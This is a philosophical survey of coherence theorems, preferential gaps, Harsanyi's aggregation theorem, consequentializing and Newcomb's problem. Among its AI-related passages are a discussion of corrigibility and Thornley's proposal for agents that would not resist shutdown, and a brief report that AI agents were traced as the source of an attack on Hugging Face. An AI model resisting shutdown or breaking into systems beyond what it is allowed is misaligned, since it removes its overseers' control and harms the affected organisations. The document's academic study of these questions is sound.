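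In *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024), John Wentworth makes the assumption explicit and proves a result from it. An agent moves between states for a fixed number of steps, its actions fully determine where it goes, and only the final state has any value. Suppose a robot can move between a kitchen, a study and a hall, but always stays where it is. If it starts in the kitchen, it ends there even though it could have reached the study, so if its behaviour is optimal, the kitchen must be at least as good as the study. By the same reasoning, if it starts in the study, the study must be at least as good as the kitchen. The same goes for the hall. The robot's behaviour can therefore be optimal only if all three rooms are equally good, in which case any other behaviour would be optimal too.

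So there are policies that no interesting utility function over final states can explain. The result no longer holds once we allow rewards along the way, because we can reward the robot for standing still. Wentworth concluded that coherence is about whether a system maximises utility "over some specific stuff", particularly things far in time from its decisions. He thought that people who object that everything maximises some utility function have usually misunderstood this, though he made an exception for Shah. His theorem involves no trades and no adversary, so it also avoids the objection that nobody will ever try to money-pump us. He pointed out that it covers only a world without uncertainty. It also assumes that the agent's utility depends on final states. This restriction, which Wentworth makes openly, keeps the theorem from being trivial, and anyone who applies the theorem to a real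 system has to defend it.

Some replies to Shah try to do without such a choice. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued that the arguments still matter, even though they do not strictly imply anything about goals. AI Impacts' summary, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, grants that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. But if a system already cares about some outcomes and pursues them inconsistently, it would get more of what it wants by becoming more consistent. That puts some pressure on it to change, or on its designers to change it. This seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than the one people had drawn from the theorems, and it applies only to a system that already has something like goals.

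Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, called Shah's argument technically sound but thought it missed a connection between coherence and goals. One way to supply that connection is to say that a system pursues a goal when a short utility function accounts for much of what it does. "Win the game", together with the rules of chess, predicts thousands of a chess program's moves. The trivial function for the twitching robot is as long as the robot's program, so it doesn't qualify.

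Requiring a utility function to be short does not rule out trivial cases, because a function that gives everything the same value is as short as possible and fits a rock. We therefore also have to require that the function explَain the system's behaviour better than a plain description of its workings would. We have to choose a language in which to measure length, as with Solomonoff induction. A length requirement could also exclude people, whose goals may take a very long time to write down. Simplicity is a reasonable sign that a utility function is informative, but the preference for simple explanations is an extra premise that does not come from the axioms.

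In 2026 Yudkowsky returned to the argument, saying that Shah's objection misses how the original version was supposed to work. He argued that developers train AI systems by grading them on later outcomes, and a system that goes in circles gets bad grades, so training would remove a preference for circular trades, as evolution did in animals. He cited as evidence the attack that July on the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced to its own agents. If those agents had formed arbitrary preferences about sequences of local decisions, he argued, they would have been too incoherent to break in.

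One commenter replied that the argument requires showing first that outcomes are what matters to the system, and then that a capable system of this kind will be dangerous. Yudkowsky's point about training supports the first part, and the commenter thought it a good one, but it is a prediction about how developers will train their systems, not a consequence of any theorem. To show that the first part can fail, the commenter imagined a pretend stock market in a school, where the pupils don't care about money and only want prices to hit numbers they find funny. They would pass up many easy profits. Someone else answered that these pupils would soon run out of money, and that those who traded coherently would then dominate the market. Both sides were now arguing about training and competition, which are questions that evidence could help settle.

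### Are there any coherence theorems?

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, raised an objection that doesn't depend on the trivial function. The coherence argument needs a theorem that, roughly, an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy unless its preferences fit expected utility. A dominated strategy is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley checked the results people had cited and found no such theorem among them.

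| Result | Does it mention dominated strategies? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | No | Whether an agent must satisfy the axioms |
| Cox's theorem | No | Everything about preferences, since it concerns beliefs |
| Dutch book arguments | Yes | Everything about preferences, since they concern beliefs |
| Complete class theorem | Yes | Whether preferences must be complete and transitive, which it assumes |

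Several readers complained that these are obviously theorems about coherence. Thornley replied that they could use the name however they liked, as long as they stopped claiming that a theorem establishes the premise.

Money-pump arguments connect an agent's preferences to its losses, but they also assume things about how the agent will behave when it meets a series of offers, so they are not theorems about preferences alone. Thornley concentrated on the pump for completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of money pumps for all four axioms. His pumps for the other three assume completeness, so his case for all four depends on it.

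Thornley argues that completeness is not a trivial assumption, though it can look like one to anyone who takes preferences to be just choices. An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. If she is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one will make her prefer it. But she may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg, so she isn't indifferent between them. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with any such gap violates completeness.

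The pump, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, uses the egg (A), the egg in slightly worse condition (A−), and the album (B). The agent prefers A to A−, but has a gap between A and B and another between A− and B. It goes like this:

- She has A, and we offer to swap it for B. She has no preference, so she may accept.
- She has B, and we offer to swap it for A−. She has no preference here either, so she may accept again.

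She now has A−, although she could have kept A, and she knew all along which offers were coming.

She could refuse either swap without acting against any preference, so the pump does not force her to end up with A−. Thornley proposed that she adopt a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has previously turned down. Under this policy, once she has given up A for B, she refuses A− and keeps B.

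He also proved that the policy never makes her act against her preferences, assuming that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which offers are coming, and that she can predict her own later choices. Suppose that she turned down X to reach a choice between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y because she likes it less than X, which leaves Z, and she likes Z even less than Y. By transitivity, she also likes Z less than X. She could see in advance that both options were worse than X, so she would never have turned X down.

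If Thornley is right, an agent with incomplete preferences can fail to fit expected utility and still avoid the losses that were supposed to follow. We can still describe such an agent mathematically by using several utility functions and saying that it prefers one option to another only when all of them agree. One function might put the egg far above the album and another far below it, while both put A above A−. Assuming completeness therefore means choosing one of two workable formalisms, and people who took completeness to be a theorem about capable agents had ruled out the other by assumption.

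### Objections to Thornley's policy

Gustafsson has a stronger version of the pump that does force an agent with gaps into a loss. It assumes that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what one can still reach, so having once had A gives the agent no reason to refuse A−. Thornley answered that Gustafsson's claim is about rationality, whereas the coherence argument is a prediction about machines. The prediction requires that capable machines will ignore what they have turned down, and there is no obvious reason why they should, since remembering it would protect them.

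Charlie Steiner objected that an agent that sticks to its earlier decisions will come to look from the outside as if its preferences are complete. Once it happens to choose the egg or the album, it will keep acting as though it had ranked them. Another commenter, Lucius, went further, arguing that decision theory is only about external behaviour, so an agent whose behaviour fits a utility function has complete preferences as far as the theory is concerned, however it works inside.

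One of Thornley's two replies is that past choices constrain later ones less than this suggests. An agent that once took the egg over the album must not now take a slightly worse album, but it may still have no preference between the egg and a slightly better album. Its preferences might take a very long time to look complete, or might never do so.

Thornley's other reply depends on what counts as an outcome. Suppose an agent pays to trade vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it will change its behaviour once it notices the cycle, but if it cares about sequences of trades, it has no reason to change because it is already getting what it wants. So nobody can predict anything from coherence without first saying what the agent's preferences are about, and once we have said that, we can detect gaps in its preferences by watching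 what it does. Thornley's argument seems the stronger one here, because an agent that follows his policy maximises a utility function only if outcomes may include everything it has turned down, and on that reading everything else maximises one too.

Thornley changed the policy in response to a further objection. Suppose someone turns down £10 for a ticket with a 90 per cent chance of winning £100. She loses, and we offer her £9. Under the policy, she must refuse, because she once turned down £10 and £9 is worse, but refusing would leave her with nothing. Thornley agreed that this is absurd, and he restricted the policy to cases in which the agent has learned nothing relevant since turning down the earlier option.

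Yudkowsky pointed out that agents can also lose by passing up free money. Wentworth had earlier suggested that an agent with gaps in its preferences should trade only for things it strictly prefers. Such an agent refuses to swap the egg for the album, even when it knows it could then swap the album for the egg and a dollar. Thornley used this case against Wentworth, but his own policy, as worded, may not cover it, because an agent that keeps the egg at the start has not previously turned down anything better. A broader rule would cover the case by forbidding the agent to follow a plan if another available plan ends in something it prefers. Like Thornley's policy, this rule does not require the agent to rank the egg against the album. Yudkowsky kept asking for a concrete case of a powerful agent that is incoherent but not dominated, and he did not accept the small examples others offered.

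Thornley himself conceded what is probably the most damaging point. His proof assumes that the agent knows in advance which trades it will face, and he later became less convinced that this is reasonable to assume about advanced AI. Without that assumption, a pump can work against an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. The agent may choose C over A, pay a penny to move up to B, and then pay another to move up to A. This example bears on transitivity more than on completeness. Complete preferences also don't protect an agent that is wrong about which trades are coming. It may turn down A because it expects something better, and then be offered only worse options.

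Even the argument against circular preferences needs a premise about what matters more. Another commenter observed that a money pump shows only that an agent must give up either its circular preferences or its concern about losing money, and it could give up the concern. The reply, made on engineering grounds, was that an agent that willingly loses money and energy may not be irrational, but it won't compete well with one that doesn't.

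Thornley has since tried to make practical use of gaps. In "Corrigibility" (2015), researchers at MIRI and elsewhere looked for a utility function that would make an agent useful and also willing to let people shut it down, but did not find a satisfactory one. Thornley thinks they failed because they considered only agents with complete preferences, which will usually care whether anyone presses the shutdown button. In "Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency" (2025), he proposed training agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length. Such an agent would have a gap between an early shutdown and a late one, and so, he argues, would not give up anything to prevent either. It is not yet known whether anyone can reliably train a powerful system this way. If it works, assuming completeness had led the earlier researchers to overlook a possible solution.

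### What the numbers attach to

Most of these disputes assume that a utility function assigns numbers to complete outcomes, such as final states or whole histories of the world. Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, questioned this in "An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions" (2020). He calls the standard picture "reductive utility". It starts with a set of possible worlds, each described in full physical detail, and treats an agent's utility function as a computation that takes one of these descriptions and outputs a number. Demski doubted that agents need such a function, since people care about their friends and their work without having a particle-level description of the universe to calculate from.

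He preferred a theory by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which utilities attach to propositions. Suppose that someone is wondering how good it would be to move to Oslo. She values moving and making friends there at 10, and moving and making none at 2, and she thinks that if she moves she has a 3/4 chance of making friends. Moving to Oslo is then worth 3/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 2 = 8. In general, for propositions A and B:

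U(A) = P(B given A) × U(A and B) + P(not B given A) × U(A and not B).

She can divide each possibility further, according to whether she finds a flat or learns Norwegian, and the same rule has to hold each time. She never has to reach a complete description of the world, and no such description has to exist.

Demski's main example is someone who wants a button to be pressed at least once and doesn't care when. A world in which anyone ever presses it has utility 1, and a world in which nobody does has utility 0. If time goes on forever, no program can compute this function. A program that reads the world's history day by day can print 1 when it reaches a press, but it can never print 0, because the press might come tomorrow. So if a utility function has to be a computation on complete worlds, it can't represent this preference, even though the preference is clear. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory,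 the agent only has to value propositions. "Someone pressed it today" is worth 1, and "nobody has pressed it yet" is worth the probability that someone eventually will.

Demski called his case orthodox because he was defending expected utility. He objected that people had added a theory of what the world is made of, and of what an agent must be able to compute, without noticing that the mathematics doesn't need either. A defender of the standard picture can reply that if there are complete worlds, the button example still has a utility function over them, whether or not any agent can compute it. That is true, but it describes the agent from a point of view the agent could never have, and Demski wanted a theory the agent could use.

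Jeffrey and Bolker still assume complete preferences, so Demski's proposal does not help someone with a preference gap between the egg and the album. It also does not limit what the propositions may be about, so they can include "Maurice stays at home, having turned down the mountains" and "Maurice eats vanilla, having turned down chocolate".

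## Can formal theories of value stay neutral between moral views?

A utility function describes what one agent prefers. Economists and philosophers use similar mathematics to rank situations by how good they are overall, and many people object to these rankings because they hold a different moral view. A ranking can be neutral between moral views if it only records which acts each view allows, but then it gives nobody a reason to change their mind. To reach a moral conclusion, a theorist must also restrict the ranking's form or assume something about what its numbers measure, and people with other moral views can reject the restriction or the assumption.

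### Harsanyi's theorem

Utilitarians think that one situation is better than another if it contains more well-being in total. Greaves (2017) points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham and Mill said almost nothing about why we should add up people's well-being rather than combine it in some other way. By the 1950s many economists also doubted that anyone could measure people's well-being on a common scale. John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) recounts that Abram Bergson had proposed replacing the sum with a "social welfare function" whose form each person could choose according to her own values. Harsanyi argued that rationality leaves much less choice about the function's form.

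His aggregation theorem is about a fixed group of people, and in Greaves's version it has three premises:

- The overall ranking of lotteries, from better to worse, satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
- For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for her also satisfies those axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle, "ex ante" because it applies before anyone knows how the lottery will turn out.

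The theorem shows that we can then choose a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function for each person such that the overall ranking follows the sum of their expected utilities:

V(L) = EU₁(L) + EU₂(L) + … + EUₙ(L)

A case with two people shows why. Suppose that (10, 0), an outcome with a utility of 10 for Ruth and 0 for Sam, is exactly as good overall as (0, 10). By the independence axiom, tossing a fair coin to choose between them is just as good overall as either one. The coin toss gives Ruth and Sam an expected utility of 5 each, and so does (5, 5) for certain. The coin toss and (5, 5) are therefore equally good for each person and, by the Pareto principle, equally good overall. So (5, 5) is no better than (10, 0).

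The general proof uses the same two ideas. The Pareto principle implies that the overall value of a lottery depends only on each person's expected utility. The expected utility axioms imply that the value of a coin toss between two lotteries is the average of their values. Only a weighted sum of people's utilities, possibly plus a constant, meets both conditions. The Pareto principle also makes every weight positive.

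The formula has no visible weights because each person's utility function has an arbitrary unit, and we can choose the units so that every weight is 1. So the theorem does not show that everyone counts equally. That would also require a unit of Ruth's utility to represent as much good as a unit of Sam's, which does not follow from the premises. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991), John Weymark therefore describes Harsanyi's results as axiomatisations of "weighted utilitarian" rules. Anyone who combines different people's preferences faces the same problem, including developers who use those preferences to train AI systems.

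Harsanyi thought he could derive equal weights without a further ethical premise. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, he argues that an impartial person should choose as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in society, and would therefore maximise average utility. But someone who doubts that everyone counts equally can also doubt that impartiality requires equal chances.

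People who care about fairness or equality can reject one of the steps in Ruth and Sam's case. Peter Diamond rejected the independence axiom for overall rankings in 1967, objecting that tossing a coin can be better than giving everything to Ruth because it gives Sam a chance. An egalitarian may instead reject the Pareto principle, because the coin toss always leaves one person with 10 and the other with nothing, while (5, 5) leaves them equal. A defender of the principle can ask for whose sake we should prefer (5, 5), since it is no better for either of them. That is an independent reason to accept the principle, though an egalitarian who values equality for its own sake will not be persuaded by it.

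### Is the utility in the theorem well-being?

Amartya Sen raised a different objection that applies even if all three premises are true. Utilitarians want to maximise the sum of well-being, whereas Harsanyi's theorem is about the sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. These utilities rank outcomes correctly for each person, but they need not measure how much better one outcome is than another.

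Suppose that each person's utility is the square root of her well-being. For Ruth, a well-being of 25 for certain is then exactly as good as a coin toss between 100 and 0, because √25 = 5 is the average of √100 = 10 and √0 = 0. Now suppose one policy gives Ruth and Sam a well-being of 36 each, and another gives Ruth 100 and Sam 0. The first has the higher sum of utilities (6 + 6 = 12, against 10 + 0 = 10), but the second has the higher total well-being (100, against 72). Harsanyi's formula therefore ranks the first policy higher, while a utilitarian who adds up well-being on this scale has to recommend the second.

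The aggregation theorem supports utilitarianism only if we also assume that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measures well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) quote Sen's verdict that the theorem remains "primarily a representation theorem". They also observe that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to accept his criticism without examining it further, while those who used utilitarian models made little effort to answer it.

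Harsanyi answered, but he seems to have missed the problem. He complained that Sen would have us choose policies by adding up people's utilities but refuse to call those utilities "welfare". He called this an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen wrote an imaginary conversation in which someone asks what welfare numbers could mean if they are not von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and is told that they come from introspection about how well off people are, and that Harsanyi's own comparisons between people must come from introspection too.

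John Broome called the disputed assumption Bernoulli's hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in 1738 that we should value a gamble by averaging what its prizes are worth to us rather than the prizes themselves. According to the hypothesis, one lottery is better for a person than another exactly when it gives her a higher expected amount of good. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome cautiously defended it by arguing that our idea of an amount of good comes from weighing possible gains against possible losses, and that utilities measure how much each counts. He later doubted that we have a clear intuitive concept of good as a quantity.

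If Broome is right, the square-root example describes well-being on the wrong scale. A life at 25 is exactly as good for Ruth as an even chance of 100 or 0, so it is halfway between them and should be called 50. To get this scale, we take the square root of each original number and multiply it by 10. The original 36 then becomes 60, while 0 and 100 stay the same.

| Measure | 36 each | 100 for Ruth, 0 for Sam |
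|---|---|---|
| Total well-being on the original scale | 72 | 100 |
| Total von Neumann–Morgenstern utility | 12 | 10 |
| Total well-being on the corrected scale | 120 | 100 |

Harsanyi and the utilitarian agree on the corrected scale, but Sen can still ask why Ruth's gain from 0 to 25 should count half as much as a gain from 0 to 100 just because of how the two compare in gambles. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark accepted that Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but did not find their proposal normatively convincing.

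### Greaves's defence of Harsanyi

Greaves argues that Sen and Weymark's question has no definite answer. She imagines a team loading cubic packages into a room. Someone asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. The answer is yes if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but no if it means twice the volume. Everyone can tell which of two cubes is bigger, but our ordinary use of "big" does not settle what "twice as big" means. She thinks that "well-being", as people used it before decision theory, was similarly indefinite. People could say which of two lives was better for someone, but nothing determined exactly how much better.

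Harsanyi would then have been making a vague word more precise. Greaves limits how theorists can redefine words, since nobody could eradicate poverty by redefining "the eradication of poverty" as owning a powerful particle accelerator. A new definition has to preserve what was already clearly true, such as that a hundred dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and she thinks Harsanyi's does.

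Greaves also looks for a rival scale that does not depend on lotteries. If well-being is happiness, we might count the distinguishable steps between two levels of happiness, or measure whatever quantity in the brain produces it. But there might be more steps between two states that differ little in importance than between two that differ a lot. Greaves thinks a scale based on which gambles are better for someone is at least connected to how much the differences matter. She accepts that Sen and Weymark would be right if "well-being" already referred to one of the other scales.

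Greaves's defence works against a critic who accepts all three of Harsanyi's premises. This critic and Harsanyi agree that 36 each is better than 100 and 0, and they agree about every lottery. They disagree only about whether to describe this as maximising total well-being or as giving extra weight to the worse off. Greaves is right that there may be nothing more to settle between them. But it is then misleading to tell someone who had the original scale in mind that Harsanyi has proved utilitarianism, since that person would expect a utilitarian to choose 100 and 0.

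Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off, and some of them disagree substantively with Harsanyi. Suppose a prioritarian thinks that a lottery is better for Ruth the higher her expected well-being, but that overall goodness is the sum of the square roots of people's well-being. If Ruth is the only person affected, a coin toss between 100 and 0 is better for her than 36 for certain, because its expected well-being is 50. But the prioritarian thinks 36 for certain is better overall, because √36 is 6 and the average of √100 and √0 is 5. She therefore rejects the Pareto principle. Redefining "well-being" does not remove this disagreement, because Harsanyi and the prioritarian would choose differently for Ruth. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the prioritarian is wrong, but she can identify and dispute the premise that assumes it.

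### Foot's objection to ranking outcomes

Harsanyi and most of his critics assume that we can say which outcomes are better overall. Philippa Foot questioned this assumption in "Utilitarianism and the Virtues", published in 1983 and revised in 1985. She was arguing against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome, of which utilitarianism is the best-known form. Foot admitted that the view has a "spellbinding force", which she traced to the simple idea that it can never be right to choose a worse state of affairs over a better one. If we grant that every choice has a best outcome in the consequentialist's sense, anyone who refuses to bring it about seems to be choosing to make things worse.

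Foot replied that there is not always such an outcome. She argued that in ordinary moral thought, we call states of affairs better or worse when we are trying to help people. A benevolent person who can rescue either a small group or a large one will think it better to save more people. But justice is also a virtue, and it forbids some acts, so a benevolent person who wants fewer killings does not therefore wish that someone would kill to prevent other killings. If the consequentialist calls the outcome of that killing "better", the word either has no clear meaning or has a sense that comes from his own theory.

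If Foot is right, Ana should refuse to answer her colleague's question about which outcome is best, at least if justice requires keeping promises. Voorhoeve, who interviewed Foot, compares her approach to Wittgenstein's because she returns phrases like "a good state of affairs" to their everyday use, where they describe what a benevolent person should want.

The 1983 version of Foot's paper says that "good state of affairs" has no meaning when applied to the results of a wrong act. Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, doubted that the phrase loses its meaning as soon as injustice is involved. People who are not consequentialists often describe a dilemma by saying that violating someone's rights would produce better results overall, and we understand them. He also thought that Foot made it hard to explain why consequentialism troubles people who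 reject it, since it should not trouble them at all if its central claim were either nonsense or private terminology. Foot had softened her position by then, and the 1985 version of her paper leaves out the sentence about wrong acts.

Scheffler's main reply is that we can state the problem without mentioning states of affairs. Suppose that killing one innocent person would prevent five similar killings and make no other moral difference. If killing innocent people is morally objectionable, how can morality forbid us to reduce the number of killings? According to Scheffler, this question relies on a principle that people use everywhere, from business to medicine: if you accept a goal, and one of two options is certain to achieve it better, it is rational, other things being equal, to choose that option. Consequentialists and non-consequentialists alike have good reason to accept this principle,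 so relying on it does not beg the question against Foot.

The principle applies only if fewer killings is a goal for the person choosing. Scheffler argues that people who accept a ban on killing must think it morally better that no killings occur than that any do, since otherwise they could not explain why someone should obey the ban when killing would benefit him. That seems right, but someone can want no killings to occur without accepting one killing as a means of preventing five, just as a loyal friend can want no betrayals to occur without being willing to betray one friend to keep five others loyal. Scheffler himself says that maximising may not be the whole of rationality, and that a defender of the ban could try to show that it reflects another part. So he has given a reason to find the ban puzzling without presupposing consequentialism, but he has not shown that Foot must accept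 it as a reason to kill.

### Turning moral theories into rankings

Other consequentialists accept Ana's judgement that she should keep her promise, and rank outcomes so that keeping it has the best one. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, explains how to do this for any theory. The consequentialist treats whatever the theory considers relevant to whether an act is right as relevant to how outcomes rank. James Dreier had described the method in 1993, using promises as his example. If a theory forbids breaking promises, the consequentialist version counts a broken promise as a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, a broken promise outweighs any amount of anything else. Ana's colleague took the first step when he added "promise broken" to his description of an outcome.

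Treating every killing as making an outcome worse does not capture a ban on killing one person to prevent five killings, because five killings make an outcome worse than one does. Consequentialisers therefore let the ranking of outcomes depend on who is choosing. Suppose Dana can stop five other people from each committing a murder only by murdering someone herself. Her ranking can put the outcome in which she kills below the one in which the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* justifies a similar ranking for promises by saying that people have a special responsibility to keep their own promises, and no such responsibility to make sure others keep theirs.

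A ranking that counts only Dana's own killings doesn't rule out murder if she knows that she will commit five murders next week unless she commits one today. One murder by her is better than five on that ranking, so she should commit the one. To rule it out, the ranking must also depend on the time of choice, so that a killing by her now is worse than any number of killings by her later.

| What Dana's ranking tells her to avoid | Kill one to stop five killings by others? | Kill one now to stop herself killing five later? |
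|---|---|---|
| Killings by anyone | Yes | Yes |
| Killings by her | No | Yes |
| Killings by her now | No | No |

Next week "now" will refer to a different time, and the same rule will forbid her to commit any of the five murders.

Most people also think morality sometimes leaves us a choice. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you have two painkillers and need both to relieve your own pain, but you could give one each to two strangers and relieve theirs. It seems you may do either, although giving them away relieves twice as much pain. One way to allow this is to rank outcomes in two ways, and to count an act as wrong only if some alternative's outcome is better on both rankings. The first ranking counts only the benefits to other people, and the second counts everyone's benefits but multiplies yours by ten. If relieving one person's pain is worth 1, keeping the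 pills scores 0 on the first ranking and 10 on the second, while giving them away scores 2 on each. Neither option is better on both rankings, so both are permissible.

The entry states that the number ten is arbitrary, and in this example any multiplier of 2 or more gives the same answer. The theorist already knows that both acts should be permissible and chooses a number to get that result, so the ranking gives no independent support for the judgement.

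### Brown on theories that no ranking fits

*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* names Dreier, Portmore and Martin Peterson among the philosophers who think that consequentialisers can represent any plausible moral theory. If they could represent every moral theory, plausible or not, consequentialism would be empty, because "maximise the good" would mean no more than "do what is right". In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) argued that they cannot represent every theory.

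Brown tried to make the consequentialiser's task as easy as possible. A ranking that gives the same verdicts as Ana's theory might still be a different theory, just as building a blue copy of your red house next door doesn't turn your house blue. To avoid this problem, he defined "the good" as whatever we must maximise in order to act rightly. If Ana's theory implies that there is such a thing, then by this definition it is already a form of consequentialism. But there may be nothing that fits the definition. Brown therefore argued that consequentialism makes a substantive claim, which he broke down into three conditions that some familiar theories violate.

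One of Brown's conditions is agent neutrality, which requires the ranking to be the same for everyone. Suppose two people are competing for the last place in a lifeboat. Under egoism, each should take it, so no single ranking of the two outcomes fits both choices, and the condition excludes egoism. It also excludes Dana's ranking, which depends on who is choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by contrast, counts egoism as a form of act-consequentialism. Whether a ban on killing even to prevent other killings is compatible with consequentialism therefore depends on which definition is used.

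Another condition is that there are no moral dilemmas. Some people think someone who has made two solemn promises and can keep only one will do wrong whatever she does. But if she has a finite number of options and can compare all their outcomes, at least one outcome is not worse than any other, so a consequentialist has to say at least one option is right.

Brown's third condition, dominance, requires a single ranking to fit a theory's verdicts about different sets of options, which excludes some plausible views. In a case Joe Horton described in 2017, two children are trapped in a collapsing building, and you can save one or both, but either way you would lose your arms. Many people think you may do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great, or save both. But it would be wrong to save only one, because you could save the other with no further sacrifice. If you could save only one child,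 however, you may either save that child or do nothing.

No single ranking gives all these verdicts. If doing nothing and saving one are both permissible when they are the only options, they must rank equally. Adding the option of saving both can't then make one of them wrong and leave the other permissible. The pair of rankings from the painkiller example does give these verdicts. Saving both children ranks above saving one on both rankings, because it helps more people for the same sacrifice. It does not rank above doing nothing on both, provided that ten times the loss of your arms outweighs the benefit to the children. So consequentialisers can represent more moral views by allowing more kinds of ranking, but each time they do, "consequentialist" becomes a less informative label.

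### Hurley's charge

Paul Hurley thinks philosophers find it natural to rank outcomes because of assumptions they made outside ethics. They usually explain an action by a desire, and treat a desire as an attitude to a proposition that the agent wants to make true. (Jeffrey and Bolker's theory also attaches utilities to propositions.) Ana's wish to keep her promise becomes a wish for a state of affairs in which she keeps it. According to the *Review of Paul Hurley Against the Tyranny of Outcomes* (2026), Hurley argues that such theories of action dictate a consequentialist ethics. If everything we do aims at some outcome, it seems obvious that we should judge what we do by its outcome.

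Hurley (2024) argues that philosophers also read outcomes into sayings that most people accept, such as "It is always right to do what's best." Ana can agree with this because she thinks that keeping her promise is the best thing for her to do. The consequentialist takes it to mean that she should bring about the best outcome, which she hasn't agreed to. In *Why Consequentialism's "Compelling Idea" Is Not* (2017), Hurley had already concluded that the supposedly compelling idea behind consequentialism gives it no independent support. The support comes from outcome-centred theories of reasons, desires and value, which he calls its roots.

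Hurley also denies that consequentialisers can represent every plausible theory. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues that their strategy either fails to reproduce a theory's verdicts or fails to produce a substantive form of consequentialism, and applies this dilemma to the ethics of both Kant and Aristotle. A simplified Kantian rule against using people merely as means shows how this could happen. A ranking based only on what people physically do may treat two acts alike when only one of them uses someone merely as a means. We could give a low rank to every outcome in which the agent uses someone this way, but we would first have to apply Kant's theory to identify those outcomes.

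In *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, Portmore objects to the textbook practice of treating consequentialism as incompatible with deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they have better results. He defends a view he calls "Kantsequentialism", on which respect for persons explains why some outcomes rank above others. That explanation is a good answer to the complaint that he arranged the ranking just to get the right verdicts. But a Kantian could agree with everything he says about respect and still wonder why it has to affect what we should do through a ranking of outcomes.

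Hurley's charge is strongest against arguments that use the appeal of "do what's best" to support maximising good outcomes. It is weaker against a ranking that Ana can adjust until it matches all her judgements, because nobody can use such a ranking to persuade her to break her promise. If the colleague also insists that everyone must rank outcomes the same way, she has to count her own broken promise as no worse than anyone else's, and he can then argue that she should break hers to prevent two other broken promises. He would need to defend that requirement, and showing that some ranking fits her view is not enough to do so.

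### Neutral or empty?

A ranking that can fit any verdicts is neutral because it rules nothing out, like Shah's utility function for the twitching robot. We can also translate in the other direction by describing utilitarianism as a theory of duty with a single rule: always produce as much happiness as possible. *Going Algorithmic* discusses whether being able to translate both ways is evidence that our moral judgements don't settle which theory is correct. At the least, being able to write someone's view as a ranking is no evidence that she is a consequentialist.

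An empty notation can still be useful. If Ana and her colleague both write their views as rankings, they can see that they disagree about whether her own promises should get special weight. But "better" has to keep the same meaning throughout their argument. In the ordinary sense, choosing a worse outcome over a better one seems odd. In Brown's sense, the better outcome is by definition the one we ought to choose, so choosing the worse one is always wrong. The colleague can't use the ordinary sense to make his principle attractive and Brown's sense to make it true of Ana's view.

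Rankings also become less flexible when they have to cover risk. Suppose Dana believes in an absolute ban on killing. If we give a killing by her a value of −1,000 and a killing by anyone else a value of −1, she must not kill one person to prevent five killings, but she should kill one to prevent 2,000. To make the ban absolute, we could say that a killing by her outweighs any amount of other value. But then she must never drive to see a friend if driving slightly raises the chance that she will kill a pedestrian. Her ranking also violates continuity, for the same reason that infinite value does.

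Dana might reply that the ban applies only when the chance of killing someone is above 1 per cent. She then prefers staying at home to a pleasant trip with a 2 per cent chance of killing someone. Now suppose that, whichever she chooses, there is a 90 per cent chance that a road closure will keep her at home anyway. The trip's chance of killing someone falls to 0.2 per cent, so she prefers to plan the trip. Mixing the same third possibility into both options has reversed her preference, which violates independence. Dana could try to avoid this by including the risk itself in her description of the outcome. Otherwise, Harsanyi's first premise, that the overall ranking satisfies the expected utility axioms, already rules out both versions of her ban.

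## Does the way Newcomb's problem is formalised decide the answer?

Dana could weigh her trip against staying at home because she knew how likely each was to kill someone. Such probabilities are harder to settle when somebody has already predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction. Newcomb's problem is the best-known case of this kind, and the way a theorist formalises it does decide the answer. The answer is "take one box" or "take both" depending on what the theorist holds fixed when comparing the two options, and neither the story nor the mathematics determines what to hold fixed. Some theorists have tried to resolve the matter by asking which agents end up with more money. They first have to agree on which problems are a fair test, and they disagree about that largely because they disagree about what to hold fixed.

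### One box or two?

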